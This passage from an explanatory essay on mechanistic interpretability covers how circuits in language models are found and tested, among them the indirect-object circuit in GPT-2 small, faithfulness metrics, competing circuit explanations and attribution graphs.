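The best-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences that break off just before a name. In one, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody, so the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

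The researchers concentrated on attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. To find the important ones, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced what one head passed to a later component with what that head computes on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The second sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name to reveal the answer. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the connection mattered. They traced these connections backwards from the output.

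The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) direct the attention of later heads away from the repeated name, and name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. They left the model's layers of neurons alone, although the model could not do the task without them. Let F be the average logit difference between the right and wrong names, M the whole model and C the circuit. They proposed three criteria:

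- A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M), so that it does the task about as well as the whole model.
- It is complete if it also responds to damage as the model does. For every set K of the circuit's parts, F(C without K) should be close to F(M without K).
- It is minimal if every part matters. For each part there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that part as well changes F noticeably.

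Completeness matters because a model may contain two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough to perform the task. A circuit that includes only one copy is faithful, but if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds.

The indirect-object circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference, and each of its parts contributed at least 1 percent in the minimality test. It did less well on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole groups of them, affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the model's full logit difference of 3.56.

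GPT-2 contains backup heads. Removing all the name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent because other heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backups came within 0.1 of the model's score, while the full circuit came within 0.46. Judged on faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would have looked better, although it was the poorer explanation and easier to show incomplete.

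The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. When a sentence about Mary was added, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Adding a sentence about John did not have this effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

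### Scores that depend on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit in other reasonable ways. The score rose substantially when they cut individual connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ignored which token each head worked on. The version closest to the circuit Wang's group described had a median score well over 100 percent, meaning that the circuit produced a stronger preference for the right name than the whole model did.

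The score even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, so a good average can hide many sentences that the circuit explains badly.

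They then turned to tiny networks compiled from known programs, where it should be clear which connections belong in the circuit. In one of these, a connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit when they replace its activation with zeros, which destroys that information, but not when they replace it with the activation from another input, which changes nothing.

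Both answers are right, but they concern different capacities. In the indirect-object task, replacing activations with zeros suits researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages suits those who want only the mechanism that selects between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little without the method used to obtain it, as with ENCODE's coverage figures, which ran from 1 to 80 percent depending on what counted as functional.

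### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. The first checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on any example. The second checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is statistically independent of its normal performance. The third adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether each of the circuit's original connections matters more than the added ones.

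| Circuit | Matches the model | Nothing relevant left without it | No spare connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled from known programs | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | no | yes | yes |
| Docstring (naming variables in Python documentation) | no | no | yes |
| Indirect object | no | no | no |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year for the end of a war) | no | no | no |

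Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang's minimality result, because Wang's group tested whole heads and could first remove other heads that might compensate.

The indirect-object and greater-than circuits did better against random circuits, beating even those with 90 percent of the model's connections on faithfulness. But a random circuit of that size is likely to lack something essential. If a behaviour needs 50 particular connections and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being included, all 50 will be present only 0.5 percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Beating random circuits is good evidence that a circuit contains important parts of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete or free of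 unnecessary parts.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit could pass every test. To find out how many would, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Many of these interpretations are incompatible. For example, one algorithm might compute "A or B, but not both", while another computes "A without B, or B without A".

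Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as an algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not identify a single explanation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the matches to one either.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise Méloux and colleagues added, so it constrains an explanation very little. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But wider networks had many more, and the last few layers of a larger network that classified handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits. Language models may be different because their tasks are much richer. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the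 problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

Having several valid explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the output. But a researcher who says "the model uses this algorithm" makes a stronger claim and needs tests that would give different results for rival algorithms.

### How an attribution graph is built

Circuits made of whole attention heads are coarse, because one head can do many unrelated jobs. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that uses smaller parts and traces one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure:

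1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many units of which only a few are active at once, but it learns to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons compute. Each unit reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute these units for the neurons on the chosen prompt. Copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, from the original model and hold them fixed. Add error terms for whatever the units fail to reproduce.
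3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output. The contribution is the unit's strength multiplied by the weight of its connection, so the contributions to a unit add up to its total input.
4. Prune the graph to the nodes and connections that most influence the output.
5. Group units that play the same role on this prompt, and label each group by hand.
6. Change the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

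After step 2, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the units are right. Units with random weights would match just as exactly, with the error terms supplying nearly everything. Without the error terms, and with attention free to change, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test used moderately hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence.

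Pruning usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Grouping nodes simplifies the graph further. For example, three units respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but they can be grouped when the model is making an acronym, because all that matters then is that the word starts with D.

### Checks in the original model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million units. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

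The researchers then intervened in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but had little effect on the units that lead the model to name a capital. When they suppressed the Texas units and activated California units taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The change to "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence than a label or a fall in the probability of "Austin". Damage to almost any important part of the model could make "Austin" less likely, but few explanations predict that this particular change will produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects.

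The connections in an attribution graph are calculated effects, so they are stronger evidence of function than the signals ENCODE had in 2012. But these effects are calculated within a replacement model, much as a reporter assay measures what DNA does outside its normal place in the genome. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses about the original model and test them with interventions.

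The interventions also have limits, because they can confirm a rough causal story without confirming every connection. The usual procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on units before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's output. They also keep attention patterns fixed, change whole groups of units at once, and usually choose the layers where the effect is largest.

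In broader checks, Ameisen and colleagues also found that the influence of one unit on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first unit in the original model, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer on but diverged more and more over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

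### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that the published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even in these cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own judgement, not the result of a formal test, but it indicates how often the method fails.

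One of the main problems with attribution graphs is that they don't explain why a model attends to particular parts of a text. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later says "Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by finding what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not how the model found it. On multiple-choice questions, the graph can trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt without explaining how the model identified B as correct.

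Error terms can also hide the mechanism. When the researchers disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The graphs also leave out inactive units by default, so they can miss cases where a model answers because something suppressed its "can't answer" units.

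The units also do not always match the concepts a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Claude completed with "during", but no unit was active on all of them. Grouping units by hand works around this problem, but it takes time and loses some information. Lindsey and colleagues warn that failing to find a dangerous mechanism would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed it.

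### Circuits in large numbers

ACDC, one of several algorithms that automate circuit discovery, removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), it selected 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections for the greater-than task and recovered all five types of component in the circuit that researchers had found by hand. But agreement with a published circuit is a modest check, since Shi's group could remove about half of that circuit's connections.

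The check is even weaker when a language model does the searching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and refers to published work on it, though it wrongly credits that work to Anthropic. An AI agent that reports finding this circuit may therefore be recalling it from its training data.

Faster methods estimate the importance of connections instead of removing each one to test it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that needs a single run of the model and is about 100 times faster than ACDC. It also doesn't need a contrasting prompt, the choice of which can substantially change the greater-than circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026) collects 13 discovery algorithms in one library, with six diagnostics and matched baselines, which makes proper checks easier to run.

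Attribution graphs have also become easier to produce. In May 2025 Anthropic released open tools for generating them, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations replicated and extended the method. The slow step was grouping units by hand, which took one to two hours per graph. *ADAG* (2026) describes graphs automatically by clustering neurons according to their connections.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a simpler approach. A language model describes each unit from five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of Gemma 2 2B, so a thousand graphs would cost around $50. They tested the method on three sets of graphs:

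| Graphs | Number | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Published examples that people had already grouped | 15 | How well labels matched the groups, compared with human and random groupings |
| Questions about capitals, like the Dallas example | 100 | Whether the method found the intermediate state or country, followed by steering |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 1,000 | Ratings by a language model, then human review of 10 |

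On the first set, a judge used each group's description to pick out passages that activated its units. It was right about 82 percent of the time for both human and automatic groups, and 55 percent for random ones. In a second test, the judge had to find the group's unit among ten descriptions. Automatic groups scored 81 percent and human ones 67 percent. This second test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from descriptions, while people also consider units' positions and connections in the graph. Neither test shows that a group has the proposed role in the model.

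The capitals questions provided better evidence. The method found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. Suppressing the group of features for that step lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying the group raised it, even when the model had originally been wrong. But the researchers already knew what to look for in this task.

Human review of the 10 most promising Wikipedia graphs turned up two that Patel and colleagues considered interesting. In one, the text described a highway that follows "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Units for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead.

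Here the reasoning comes closest to ENCODE's step from signal to function. River units might be active because the model is planning to name a river, or because highways often follow rivers. The graph indicates that these units contribute to the replacement model's output, but that fits both explanations. Patel and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and their main text reports steering only for the capitals questions.

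A more specific test would replace the river units with units for another kind of place and check whether the continuation changes to match, as it did in the swap between Texas and California. Even suppressing and amplifying every group would take little compute. With about eight groups per graph, a thousand graphs would need some 16,000 short runs of a small model, plus the same number for a baseline of random groups of equally influential units.
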